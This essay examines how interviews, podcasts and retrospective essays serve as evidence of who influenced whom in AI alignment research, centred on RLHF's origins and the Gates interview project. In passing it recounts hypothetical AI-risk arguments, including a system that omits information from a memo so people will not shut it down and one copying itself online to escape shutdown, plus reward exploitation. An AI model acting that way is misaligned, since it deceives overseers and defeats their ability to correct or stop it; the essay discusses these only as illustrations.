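# Interviews and oral histories as evidence of who influenced whom in AI alignment research

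## What does it mean to say that one idea influenced another, and what can a participant tell us about it?

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems behave as their builders intend. The field is young, and much of its history comes from what its own researchers have said in interviews, podcasts, memoirs and essays, often years after the work. A typical account is a single sentence, such as "our method came out of worries about advanced AI." *AI Alignment and LLMs* (Wood-Thomas, 2022), a lecture for computer science students at Princeton, similarly traced the whole field to books like *Superintelligence* and fears of an AI takeover.

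Such a sentence is a lineage claim: a statement that one person, text or idea influenced a later idea, method or research programme. It sounds like a single claim, but at least five fit inside it:

- The researcher came across the worries (exposure).
- The researcher used something from them in the method (uptake).
- The worries moved the researcher to do the work (motive).
- The worries brought in money, colleagues or permission (resources).
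- Without the worries the work would not have happened, or would have come later or differently (counterfactual dependence).

A participant can be right about the first three and wrong about the last two, so how much their word should count depends on which of the five is at issue.

### The worries and the method

Before deep learning (the training of large neural networks) came to dominate AI, a few writers argued that a very capable machine could be dangerous even if nobody intended harm. The main ones were Eliezer Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Their arguments are the classical AI-risk ideas. The usual illustrations resemble the story of King Midas, in that people get exactly what they asked for but not what they wanted. TIME retells one of these in an interview with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano: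 people tell an AI system to maximise the output of a paper-clip factory, and it turns every atom on Earth into paper clips, including human bodies.

One method that people trace to these worries is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, and its designer writes a formula, called the reward function, to score the results. Such formulas are hard to write well, and programs exploit their flaws. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) mentions programs that quit a game early to avoid losing points.

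RLHF replaces the formula with people's judgements. First, people compare outputs and say which is better. Engineers then train a second model, called a reward model, to score each output, so that the outputs people preferred tend to score higher. Finally, they train the original system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The reward model makes this practical because it can score outputs that no person has looked at.

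Christiano, whom TIME describes as one of the principal architects of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first worked on it at OpenAI with simulated robots and games. He and his colleagues later moved to language models. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which includes examples from 2025, covers RLHF together with the rest of post-training, the tuning that follows a language model's first training on raw text. Lambert observes that in practice people now use RLHF to raise performance on specific skills.

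### What a participant can know

Exposure is the easiest of the five to establish. Researchers know roughly what they have read and whom they have talked to, and they leave traces. Christiano had been active since 2010 on LessWrong, the web forum where Yudkowsky published many of his arguments, according to *What just happened?*, an essay on the field's history by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021. But no participant can supply a complete list, because people forget where they met an idea and can meet the same idea in several places. A contributor to *The AI people have been right a lot*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked whether a recent book on AI catastrophe held much that *Terminator* and *The Matrix* had not already covered. A researcher who worried about runaway machines in 2015 may have got the worry from Bostrom, from films, or from both.

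For uptake, we can at least compare the earlier text with the later one. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano lists the views on alignment that he held in 2015 and includes a "treacherous turn" among the difficulties. That is Bostrom's term for a system that behaves well until it is strong enough to stop doing so. Distinctive vocabulary like this is good evidence that an idea spread, but it doesn't show by what route, and Christiano wrote the list eight years after he held those views.

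Resemblance alone is much weaker evidence. Kaufmann and colleagues trace modern RLHF to preference-based reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from comparisons instead of numerical scores, and they credit two groups with introducing it independently in 2011. Had one group published two years after the other, a historian could easily have inferred that the earlier work influenced the later. The psychologist B. F. Skinner proposed a sensible test for literary borrowing in *Verbal Behavior*. Besides finding a similar passage in a book the author could have read, one must show that the author was unlikely to have written the words for other reasons.

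The ideas a researcher takes up and the motive for using them can also have different sources. Christiano told TIME that the first OpenAI project grew out of his own long thinking about alignment and other people's work, especially in robotics, on learning reward functions for tasks that are hard to specify. On that account, his concerns about alignment were a reason for the project, and roboticists were already working on the technical problem (who counts as the originator is a separate dispute). Lambert describes modern RLHF as a combination of three bodies of work: the study of human preferences in philosophy, psychology and economics; optimal control and reinforcement learning; and deep learning. He doesn't list fear of advanced AI, but he is mostly asking where the concepts and tools came from, so his history and Christiano's could both be correct.

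Participants' accounts are most useful as evidence of motive, because often nobody else has recorded it. Christiano says that the more ambitious alignment methods he cared about all involved learning from expensive human judgements, and that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought even the basic version impractical. He worked on the basic version so that people could move on to fixing its deeper faults, a motive that nobody could infer from the algorithm. *What just happened?* makes the same point as an accusation, arguing that very little distinguishes OpenAI's papers on RLHF from what a far-sighted person who cared only about more capable systems would have done. If that is right, studying the method cannot reveal the motive, and the only evidence is what people said about it, at the time or later.

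Participants have first-hand access to their own motives but can't measure them. A researcher may want to reduce a risk, enjoy the engineering and hope to impress colleagues, all in the same week, and has no way of working out how much each motive mattered. Other people's motives are even harder to judge. In the comments under Christiano's post, he and a critic, Oliver Habryka, disagreed about the motives of John Schulman, whose team Christiano credited with building ChatGPT. Habryka thought Schulman cared about safety and would not have worked on RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it was clearing the way for commercial products. Christiano doubted this because, he said, Schulman "wants to make useful stuff".

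Resources leave more written records, such as budgets, hiring dates and lists of authors. Christiano's account mentions many resources. He had considered a first project with synthetic feedback, generated by an algorithm, until his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that real human feedback would be more compelling. In mid-2017 Alec Radford helped him build a prototype with language models, which did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who joined that year, started a larger team on language models in 2018. A participant can vouch for having received this help, but a claim about why others gave it, such as "we got the team because management feared advanced AI", needs management's testimony.

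That leaves counterfactual dependence, which nobody observes. It is a judgement even for the person who did the work. It also comes in different strengths, and Christiano answers each differently:

- Would anyone have done RLHF without his group? Yes, it was "definitely going to be done sooner or later".
- Would it have come later? Yes, once it mattered commercially.
- Would it have looked different? Possibly, since he saw value in pushing people towards a cleaner, more flexible method.

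He even estimates his own effect, though he calls the figures wild guesses. He reckons that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years, and perhaps brought powerful AI a few days closer.

Habryka did not accept that RLHF was inevitable. He pointed out that between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, Anthropic was the only other capabilities-focused laboratory to build its own RLHF pipeline, and much of its staff came from OpenAI. This is the right kind of evidence to ask for, because the closest thing to a test of inevitability is whether independent teams develop the same method. It is not decisive, because Christiano claimed that others would have turned to RLHF once money depended on it, and his group had started before then. The two also estimated how much sooner powerful AI would arrive because OpenAI released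 ChatGPT. Christiano guessed one to four weeks, and Habryka guessed closer to eight to sixteen. Both were well informed and argued largely from the same public facts.

The opposite story is also easy to write. *The counterfactual quiet AGI timeline*, an imagined history on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a world without safety incentives in which firms have little interest in training on human preference data, because it is expensive and a blacklist is enough. Christiano's version deserves more weight because he knew some of the people who would have done the work in his place, but he is still predicting what they would have done.

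A commenter under his post pointed out that counterfactual claims also do not add up to a whole, as shares of credit would. If each of two founders would have given up without the other, each can truthfully say that the company would not exist without them. Two researchers can likewise both be right when they say "it would not have happened without me".

### When somebody said it

The historian Quentin Skinner doubted that testimony could establish influence at all. In *The Limits of Historical Explanations*, Skinner (1966) argued that when a historical figure says an earlier thinker influenced him, the historian learns only that he said so. The figure may be lying, may have picked up the ideas second-hand, or may be naming a fashionable authority to hide a duller source, and Skinner saw no procedure for choosing among these explanations. He thought comparing texts was no better, since any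 resemblance might be chance, and finding every idea of Locke's in Hobbes, in identical language, would show copying, which is not what anyone means by influence. He concluded that historians who trace influences are reduced to "betting and guessing".

This is too harsh for a field whose members can still answer questions and argued largely in dated public posts. Skinner also treats influence as a single relation, whereas documents can confirm exposure or resources even when they don't reveal motive. He concedes in a footnote that dates can refute a claim, because nobody takes ideas from a person who lived later. His objection mostly holds for motive and counterfactual dependence, but some guesses about them are better than others, and the date of a statement helps a lot in telling which.

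A contemporaneous document is a dated record made during the work, such as a paper, forum post, email or code log. A participant account is what someone who took part says about an episode, and it is retrospective if the speaker already knew the outcome. Christiano's post of 25 January 2023 is a retrospective account, because it describes work he did between 2017 and 2020 and was published less than two months after the release of ChatGPT. It mentions his first post on the subject, from 2015, which is a contemporaneous document and the place to start for anyone who wants to know what he thought then.

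*What just happened?* compares an interview given during the work with a later recollection, both about why OpenAI built larger language models. Karen Hao reports in *Empire of AI* that Amodei told her in 2019 that the company wanted a model strong enough for people to give it feedback and talk with it about human values. Irving, quoted in *The Infinity Machine*, recalls that the team struggled for a while and then decided to "just make the language models stronger". Amodei spoke before ChatGPT existed, so hindsight about it cannot have affected his answer, but knowing that he was explaining his employer's strategy to a journalist may have.

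Documents have gaps too. The historian of science Frederic Holmes, in *Historians and Contemporary Scientific Biography*, describes a hope among historians that email, if nobody deletes it, will one day provide the record of informal exchanges that scientists' letters used to provide. At AI companies, much of that material is private. *What just happened?* reports that Amodei argued for the importance of sheer computing power in a long document around 2018 but never released it, so most readers can know the document only through somebody's recollection. Citation counts, another measure of influence, cover only the influences that authors chose to acknowledge in print.

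Sometimes a record exists but nobody has checked it. Habryka remembered Christiano arguing, before ChatGPT, that RLHF was unlikely to have such a large commercial effect. He added that he might be misremembering, and that some of the discussion had been online, so it might be worth going back through their comment histories.

### Why people argue about it

These lineage claims affect how much credit and blame early safety work deserves. If fear of advanced AI produced RLHF, and nothing else would have produced it at the time, then that work can take credit for a technique that helps language models do what their users ask. It also bears responsibility for the consequences. *What just happened?* argues that alignment researchers played a major role in advancing AI capabilities through RLHF, the scaling of language models and finally ChatGPT, whose launch drew many billions of dollars into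 the field. Early safety work deserves less credit and less blame if others would have developed RLHF anyway.

Habryka complained that researchers had defended their work on RLHF in earlier arguments by saying it would probably not happen without them, so they could hardly argue afterwards that others would have done it. Christiano denied ever having thought that RLHF would not happen. He defended the work by its timing, saying that doing it early let people start sooner on the next problem and that his group did it before it was a big deal commercially. His position is consistent, but it requires the early start to have helped alignment more than it helped everyone else who was building AI, and we cannot settle whether it did from Christiano's memory of 2017, however accurate.

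## What interviews and recollections exist, and what was each collected for?

Christiano's 2023 essay is unusual because he wrote it to explain what his own work on RLHF had led to. In most of the interviews that people now quote on the history of alignment, the interviewers wanted forecasts, opinions about risk or a good podcast episode, and some wanted to change the other person's mind. Remarks about where an idea came from tend to turn up in answers to questions about something else.

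### The Gates interviews

The largest collection comes from Vael Gates, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, who interviewed 97 AI researchers by video call in February and March 2022. According to *Interviews*, the project's web page, Gates picked 92 of them at random from submissions to the 2021 meetings of NeurIPS and ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences, and found the other 5 through recommendations. Each conversation lasted 40 to 60 minutes.

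Eighty-six of the conversations were part of an academic study overseen by an ethics board. The other 11, with six conference authors and the five recommended people, also served as training material. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates (2022) recommended these 11 conversations to anyone "interested in doing outreach with AI researchers", meaning talking to those researchers about long-term risks from AI.

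Gates chose whom to email at random, but the sample includes only people who answered a stranger's email. In a talk that summer, *Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI*, Gates (2022) explained that the email did not mention risks from advanced AI, so as not to bias the sample. That was sensible for a study of opinion, but the sample is less suited to a history of alignment research because many interviewees were early in their careers. Of the 81 whose doctoral start date the team could find, half had started within the previous six years, in 2016 or later, so few of them could have seen first-hand how the field began.

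Gates opened by asking interviewees what they worked on, how they came to that topic, and what motivated them, which is what a historian would most want to know. Everyone described their area, but Gates soon cut the part about origins and motives from the standard list of questions, and only 22 of the 97 interviews contain an answer to it.

Most of the hour was about the future. Gates asked the researchers what excited and worried them about AI, what the world might look like in fifty years, and when AI might be able to do every human job. Gates then gave them two arguments to judge.

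One argument was the King Midas problem in a company setting. People tell a highly intelligent AI system to maximise profit without exploiting anyone, running out of money or causing side effects, and it pursues something they never intended. The other argument was about what Gates called instrumental incentives. The same system notices that its plans fail whenever people switch it off. It needs their approval, and they want a one-page memo, so it leaves out the information that would make them stop it. It avoids shutdown even though nobody gave it a survival instinct, because almost any goal is easier to reach while it is running.

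Both are classical AI-risk ideas, and Gates's talk introduced the instrumental argument with a quotation from Bostrom. If an interviewee agreed with the argument, that shows how they reacted to Bostrom's idea when Gates put it to them, but not whether the idea had ever affected their research.

Gates's team then labelled the replies. Of the 97 people, 55 called the alignment argument valid at some point and 40 never did. For the instrumental argument, 55 called it valid at some point and 36 never did. The rest gave no usable answer. Those who disagreed often said that ordinary progress would solve the problem, that nobody would design the objective that way, or that testing and human oversight would catch it.

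These totals are less reliable than they look, because the team counted anyone who ever said "valid" as a supporter, whatever else they said. Of the 95 people who responded to the alignment argument, 58 called it invalid at some point, so at least 18 must have given both verdicts in the same conversation. An assistant who was not blinded, and may have known the study's purpose, did most of the labelling, and Gates did not check every label.

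The most useful figures for tracing influence are those on exposure. Of the researchers interviewed, 76% had heard of AI safety in some form, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. So as late as early 2022, we can't assume that someone publishing at a leading machine-learning conference knew the alignment literature even by name. Another 30 people who had not heard of alignment still called the argument for it valid. They had only just encountered it, so their answers aren't evidence of their earlier thinking, but they are evidence that people can accept the argument after very little reading. If one of them wrote about misaligned objectives a year later, a historian could easily but wrongly infer that they had long known Bostrom's work.

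Some researchers may also have come across the problem in their own work. Among reinforcement-learning researchers, 30% did not endorse the alignment argument, compared with 57% of computer-vision researchers. Each group had about 19 people. People who train agents on reward functions regularly see those functions go wrong, which could make the argument feel familiar. This explanation is a guess, and Gates (2022), in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, called the comparisons between subfields chaotic and said not to trust them.

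### When the interview becomes the influence

Five to six months after the interviews, Gates emailed 86 of the participants, and 82 replied. The email asked two yes-or-no questions: had the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and had it caused them to do anything new in their work? To the question about beliefs 51% said yes, and to the question about work 15% did. (Gates's write-up bears the date 2/1/2022, before the first interview took place, so the year must be a slip. Dated documents need checking too.)

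Each "yes" is a small claim about influence, and in some ways a very well-supported one. We know when the conversation took place, we have a transcript of it, and Gates asked about its effect within half a year. Very few claims about the origins of alignment research have similar evidence.

Even so, the 51% is hard to interpret. There was no comparison group of similar researchers whom Gates had not interviewed. In April and May 2022, between the interviews and the follow-up, AI companies announced several striking systems, including the image generator DALL-E 2 and DeepMind's Gato, which could chat, play Atari games and control a robot arm. Someone who was more worried by August might have credited the interview with a change caused by this news. A bare "yes" also doesn't show which belief changed or in which direction. And because Gates was the one asking, respondents may have found it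 awkward to say no.

What people said during the interviews gives some support to their later answers. Before the call ended, Gates had asked 58 interviewees whether they had changed their mind about anything, and 24 said they had. Those 24 were much more likely to report a lasting effect months later. But none of the people who reported a new action at work had said during the interview that they would be interested in working on alignment, which Gates found strange. This may be because Gates tended not to ask about that interest when people seemed unconvinced. Still, this is a reason to be cautious about inferring what researchers went on to do from what they said they might do.

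Gates was open about not being a neutral interviewer. In the notes to the first transcripts, Gates compared the interviews to therapy, "which is also about changing beliefs and behaviors", and argued that a friendly relationship makes people more open, whatever the arguments. When researchers said that people could simply turn off a dangerous system, Gates often replied that a system with human-level reasoning might foresee this and copy itself onto the internet. Some interviewees received reading material afterwards. Anyone who uses these researchers' later opinions as evidence of what machine-learning people came to believe unprompted has to allow for the influence of the interviews and the reading material.

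The project published transcripts from the 83 researchers who agreed to share them anonymously. Anonymity probably made people franker, but it removes the information we would need to check a claim about who influenced whom. If an interviewee says that a workshop in 2014 turned them towards safety research, we can't check whether they attended it or compare their papers from before and after. We also can't tell whether two anonymous speakers had the same supervisor, which matters if we want to count them as independent witnesses. Two people, Michael Littman and David Duvenaud, later let Gates publish their transcripts under their own names.

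### What the Duvenaud transcript supports

Gates interviewed David Duvenaud, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Toronto, on 2 February 2022. *Interview with David Duvenaud* (Gates, 2022) begins with a question about how he came to work on his area of deep learning. Duvenaud said the earliest thing he could "really remember" was finding the webpage of Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher who argues there that beauty, humour, creativity and surprise can have technical definitions. He then named E. T. Jaynes's book on probability theory as the biggest development, and said he later turned to deep learning reluctantly, because it worked so well.

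This is decent evidence that Duvenaud read Schmidhuber's page and that it impressed him, but weak evidence for anything more. He gave no date, and the earliest influence a person remembers may not be the earliest they had. He did not say that he used any of Schmidhuber's definitions, and he ranked Jaynes higher. The answer also does not show that Schmidhuber led him to AI safety. Gates had asked about his machine-learning topic, which is easy to miss because most of the conversation is about AI risk.

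Later Gates did ask the interviewee when he had first heard of AI safety, but the published transcript replaces his answer with a bracketed note that he mentioned an early example of discussing the concept. That answer was probably the most valuable one in the interview for the history of alignment.

Other parts of the conversation are more useful. Duvenaud said he had read a lot of Paul Christiano and Andrew Critch, another alignment researcher, and described how his own worries differed from Yudkowsky's. He was reporting exposure to particular authors, whose work we can read and compare with his. He also said he had stayed close to the AI-safety community because the people impressed him, especially their honesty with themselves, and he wanted to spend time with them. Citation counts would not show this motive. But he doubted his own account. He told Gates "I don't think our motivations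 are very clear to us", guessed that status was probably his strongest one, and said that many academics have flimsy stories about why they work on their particular niche. He allowed that he might still be doing this himself.

He also described work that left no public trace. He would start on a safety problem, demonstrate it in a toy setting, decide that the point was obvious and give up halfway. Nearly every time, he said, somebody else then wrote the same paper and it proved useful. If he was right, these were independent discoveries, and anyone who later found his drafts might wrongly think the published authors had borrowed from him. Only somebody who was there could tell us that the drafts existed, but we would need the drafts to judge how similar they were to the published papers.

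The transcript also shows how editing and transcription can affect the evidence. Duvenaud first put his time on AI-safety research at about 1,000 hours, then decided this was too high and said 400 or 500, so a short quotation could accurately give either figure. He also credited a writer with the idea that people who stop being useful end up without power, but the transcriber caught only a first name, "Dean", followed by a gap. In a passage about research at Anthropic, the words "opening eyes" appear where he almost certainly said something like "OpenAI". Software and typists both make mistakes with proper names, and claims about who influenced whom depend on those names.

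Still, the transcript has a clear date. If Duvenaud says in later work that AI will push people out of economic and political power, the transcript shows that he was already saying so in February 2022, well before ChatGPT.

### Earlier and smaller series

Alexander Kruel, a contributor to LessWrong, ran a much simpler project in 2011 and 2012. He emailed AI researchers a list of questions and posted their replies. He mainly wanted forecasts of when machines would reach human-level intelligence and how likely this was to end very badly.

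These replies are valuable because nobody answering Kruel in 2011 could know that OpenAI would exist or that language models would matter. They were also written, so they avoid misheard names. But Kruel asked what people expected, and a researcher who had read all of Yudkowsky had no particular reason to mention it. Vocabulary is also a poor guide to influence, because a respondent who used a phrase from the AI-risk literature might have picked it up from the question.

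In 2019 and 2020 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, talked to a few researchers about why they were relatively hopeful that AI would turn out well. Because the group chose them for their opinions, we can't use the conversations to estimate what the field thought, but they do record named people's views before GPT-3 or ChatGPT.

Christiano was one of them. He said that failure to align AI made the future about 10% worse in expectation, but immediately added "I made up 10%, it's kind of a random number". He then pointed out that he was using a narrow idea of alignment that left out other risks from AI. Quoting only the figure would make him sound more certain, and less worried about AI in general, than he was.

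*Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports on 17 interviews with AI-safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024. Euan McLean did the interviews because many of the field's ideas exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations, a reason that applies to history too. He asked what the first human-level AI would look like, how AI could cause a catastrophe, what might prevent one, and what mistakes the AI-safety community had made.

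The question about mistakes comes closest to covering who influenced whom. Respondents answered it with claims about what earlier safety work had caused, and they had watched some of it happen. Some said that the field had relied too much on theory or had been too insular. Others said that it had supported the leading AI companies and so encouraged a race, or that it had neglected policy.

McLean chose interviewees for their range of opinions and backgrounds, for their seniority, and because he could reach them. He approached members of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, but none was available. Many of the people he interviewed criticised MIRI. Anyone using the series to judge MIRI's influence would therefore hear from its critics but from nobody inside it, as McLean warned.

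He also warned that if seven people mentioned a view, the other ten did not necessarily reject it, because he did not discuss every topic with everyone. Similarly, a respondent who never mentioned *Superintelligence* as an influence may have had no occasion to.

Unlike most of Gates's interviewees, McLean's are named when he quotes them, so we can compare what they said with what they had written. For example, Daniel Filan recalled that not so long ago many people expected the first general AI to resemble AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, because everyone was excited about that breakthrough. We could check this against forum posts from the time. However, McLean published his interpretation with selected quotations, usually wrote it up one to four months after the interview, and thanked many of the participants for comments on early drafts. Such comments help catch errors, but they also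 gave speakers a chance to influence how he presented them.

### Podcasts, books and company videos

Gates and McLean were at least trying to find out what a group of people thought, while a podcast host has to find guests whom listeners will want to hear for several hours. Long podcasts are still among the best sources for this history, because guests have time to explain and qualify their answers, and anyone can usually check the recording.

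The best-known attempt to make a history out of interviews is *The Scaling Era: An Oral History of AI, 2019-2025* (Patel and Leech, 2025), a book of excerpts from Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. The speakers include Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic; Demis Hassabis of DeepMind; the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever; Yudkowsky; and Mark Zuckerberg. Gavin Leech had been the podcast's head of research, according to Arena Magazine's *Dwarkesh Patel's Chronicle of Intelligence*.

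Oral historians have more often recorded steelworkers, coalminers and people who had been enslaved, on the theory that official archives leave them out. *Between Hype and History*, a spring 2026 review essay in American Affairs, pointed out that Patel instead recorded those "at the very center of power". The reviewer mostly admired Patel's book and thought the view from inside was worth having because outsiders had documented this world so poorly, but also called the book "a community talking to itself". Neither Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and a critic of large language models, nor Gary Marcus, another prominent sceptic, appears in it. The main dissenter is François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI test.

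People at the centre can explain why they approved a decision, such as spending on larger models. But the interviews and recollections mostly leave out people who could contradict them, like an engineer who remembers the decision differently or an outsider who had the same idea but no budget.

The speakers are also less independent of one another than their number suggests. American Affairs describes a small world in which researchers attended the same programmes, worked at the same companies and went to the same house parties. All seven of Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI. If five people from this circle give the same account of why scaling began, each may be remembering it independently, or they may all be repeating a story they have told each other.

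Patel, the host, also belongs to the circle. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer session for the book's launch, he talked with Trenton Bricken and Sholto Douglas, two Anthropic researchers who had been guests on his show. He told them that the podcast's output "just comes from you and a couple other people" who feed him ideas, in a group chat and in person. Bricken replied that he also benefited from hearing what everyone else said, and that it was all regurgitation in one way or another.

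A moment earlier, the three of them had improvised a claim about where an idea came from. Patel was comparing how children, adults and language models trade memory for understanding, and he credited an insight to Terrence Deacon, whose book one of the others had recommended. Douglas asked whether this wasn't a bit like a theory of the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, and Patel agreed that he had "probably" got it from there. He may well have been right, but Douglas had suggested the source, and an excerpt that began with Patel's answer would make it look as though Patel had remembered it unaided.

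Patel chooses guests more carefully than the famous names might suggest. He said he often turns down influential people, and asks himself whether he wants to spend one or two weeks reading everything a guest has written. Such preparation should make it harder for a guest to tell a convenient story unchallenged. It does not make the guests representative, and he does not choose them for having been present at a particular decision.

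The editing causes a different problem by joining separate conversations. Patel and Leech cut up more than a hundred recordings for the book and arranged the pieces by theme in eight chapters, with around a dozen fragments in each. A reader may go straight from Amodei on why scaling works to another speaker on the same subject, although the two conversations took place at different times and neither speaker was answering the other. Patel said that when he read the book he realised how the insights connected. The ideas may connect, but placing two passages side by side does not show that either speaker influenced the other. To find out who said what first, we have to check the dates of the episodes.

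Even in the last chapter, where everyone is asked the same question, the answers are harder to compare than they seem. The chapter collects predictions of when artificial general intelligence will arrive, and Arena Magazine points out a footnote warning that each interviewee defines the term differently. The meanings of words like "influenced" and "inspired" can vary just as much between speakers, usually with no note to alert the reader.

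In most cases a doubtful excerpt can be checked against the full episode. The printed text is also fairly close to speech. American Affairs found that Patel had cleaned up the transcripts somewhat but left many run-on and interrupted sentences. These make the text tiring to read but useful as evidence, since hesitation is one of the first things a tidy edit removes. However, the publisher's description of *The Scaling Era* (Stripe Press, 2025) lists two previously unpublished interviews, with the Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan and the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Readers of the new book had no public episode to check for those two, and a historian would very much want Kaplan's full account of scaling.

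Company-made videos give outsiders even less evidence. When Anthropic's co-founders discuss the company's origins in a video Anthropic produced, the company controls who speaks and what stays in the final cut. The speakers may be sincere, and they know things nobody else does. But if one of them objected to another's version and the objection was cut, viewers wouldn't know. The video is good evidence of the account the company was happy to give in public. To learn whether the founders agreed on it, we would need the unedited footage or documents from the time.

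People who write retrospective essays are self-selected, and mostly write when they have something to explain, defend or complain about. They also edit their own accounts, and no interviewer asks them unwelcome questions. Forum posts partly make up for this because readers can reply. Habryka challenged Christiano's account of RLHF more rigorously than most podcast hosts challenge their guests, and both sides' arguments are preserved in writing with dates.

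| Series | Sample | Date | Purpose | Use for lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kruel's questions | AI researchers who answered his emails | 2011–2012 | Collect forecasts and opinions on AI risk | Named views from before RLHF; little about where they came from |
| AI Impacts conversations | A few researchers who were relatively hopeful about AI | 2019–2020 | Learn why they were hopeful | Named views from before GPT-3 and ChatGPT |
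| *Interviews* (Gates) | 97 AI researchers: 92 random picks from conference submissions, 5 recommended | February–March 2022; follow-up 5–6 months later | Study reactions to AI-risk arguments; help with outreach | Rough baseline for exposure; 22 answers on origins or motives, mostly impossible to check |
| McLean | 17 AI-safety experts, none from MIRI | March 2023–February 2024 | Map the field's views on strategy | Judgements about the field's past mistakes, some under the speaker's name |
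| Patel and Leech | Excerpts from podcast guests, mainly leading figures in AI | Book published in 2025 | Explain AI through the people building it | Decision-makers' stated motives; full episodes needed for date and context |
| Company-made videos | Founders and staff whom the company selects | Usually after the events | Present the company to the public | The company's public account of its motives |
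| Retrospective essays | Authors who decide to write | After the events | Explain, defend or criticise past work | Detailed claims, sometimes with critics' replies |

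## How accurately do scientists remember where their ideas came from?

Duvenaud told Gates that he did not think people's motives, including his own, were very clear to them. Psychologists have tested this in experiments, and historians of science have compared well-known scientists' recollections with letters and notebooks from the time. Both found many errors. People usually remember what they worked on, but they are much worse at remembering dates, who thought of what, and what prompted an idea.

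### What prompted the idea?

In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a laboratory ceiling and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. Most people did not find the hardest solution, which was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. After they had been stuck for several minutes, Maier walked past and casually set a cord moving, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds.

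Maier then asked how they had got the idea. Some said it had just dawned on them, and a psychology professor described imagining monkeys swinging from trees. Even after persistent questioning, slightly fewer than a third mentioned the moving cord, and some of those may have been guessing. Maier had also tried twirling a weight on a cord, a hint he knew to be useless. Everyone who saw this hint before the real one said it had helped, and denied that the real one had played any part.

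In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) used results like these to argue that when somebody asks why we did something, we look for a likely cause instead of remembering the actual one. We get the answer right when the real cause was noticeable and plausible, and wrong otherwise.

They tested this with experiments of their own. In one, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", which was expected to make them answer "Tide" when later asked to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, memorising the words raised the share of students who gave the expected answer from 10% to 20% on average. Nearly all the students could recall the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. In another experiment, 52 passers-by judged the quality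 of four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position, and when the interviewers asked about it, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

People also credited things that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a baby drowns. Some versions described the baby's messy crib. The description had no detectable effect on the scene's emotional impact, but 86% of those who read the description said it had increased the impact.

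Suppose a machine-learning researcher says that *Superintelligence* prompted a project. The book is a memorable and plausible cause, so on this theory the researcher might name it whether or not it had much effect. They could still be right, because people report memorable and plausible causes most accurately. The bigger worry is that the account leaves out other causes, such as a colleague's passing remark or a bug that made one approach look better than another.

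Scientists' own descriptions of discovery fit this picture. Nisbett and Wilson quote the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who recalled that a key idea came to him as he put his foot on the step of an omnibus. He could not say what had produced it, and nothing in his earlier thoughts seemed to have prepared the way for it.

People can also misremember their own earlier opinions. In an experiment by Goethals and Reckman (1973), which Nisbett and Wilson describe, high-school students gave their views on busing children to integrate schools. One to two weeks later they discussed the issue in small groups, where a student working for the experimenters argued hard against the group's view. Most of those who had supported busing changed sides. When asked to recall their original answers, they remembered, on average, having opposed it, even though the experimenters had warned that they would check the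 answers against the original forms. No student reported that the discussion had changed their position.

That should worry anyone who asks a researcher what they believed about AI risk in 2015. The researcher may sincerely project a current view backwards, and then leave out the person who changed their mind, since as far as they remember nothing changed. (Knowing how things turned out adds a further distortion, hindsight bias.)

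Nisbett and Wilson admitted to choosing situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. They also recognized that a participant might correctly name some other, more important cause. Their numbers show how often this could happen. If 10% of students say "Tide" without any prompting and 20% say it after learning the word pair, about half of the prompted students who said "Tide" would have said it anyway. For them, "my mother uses Tide" may have been a good explanation, but nobody can tell which students they were.

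*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) was harsher. It concluded that Nisbett and Wilson had reviewed earlier research selectively, and that their results did not hold up when checked for demand characteristics, the cues in an experiment that suggest to participants what they should say. For example, someone who thinks stockings must differ in quality is unlikely to tell an interviewer that they chose a pair because it was on the right. *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* contrasts Nisbett and Wilson with Ericsson and Simon, who argued in 1984 that verbal reports were a rich source of data if researchers combined them with other kinds of data. Much of Ericsson and Simon's case concerned people who think aloud during a task. A researcher's notes from the week of an experiment are much closer to thinking aloud than a podcast interview ten years later is.

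The claim that people have almost no access to the causes of their own thinking remains disputed. It is safer to make the narrower claim that people give confident, sensible-sounding explanations even when they have missed a cause that an experimenter can demonstrate. A sensible explanation is therefore weak evidence that nothing else influenced the person's thinking.

### Who talked to whom, and when?

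Many claims about influence rest on simpler facts than what caused an idea, such as who was talking to whom in a given year. These facts are often no easier to remember.

*The Problem of Informant Accuracy* (Bernard, Killworth and colleagues, 1984) reviewed studies that compared what people reported with an independent record. Several of the best were the researchers' own. In one, deaf people in Washington who communicated by teletype ranked the other members of their group by how often they were in contact. Then 25 members logged their messages for three weeks. The person they contacted most was among their top four choices only 52% of the time. The researchers ran seven such experiments, including one on an email network that recorded every exchange automatically. Overall, people could recall or predict less than half of their communications.

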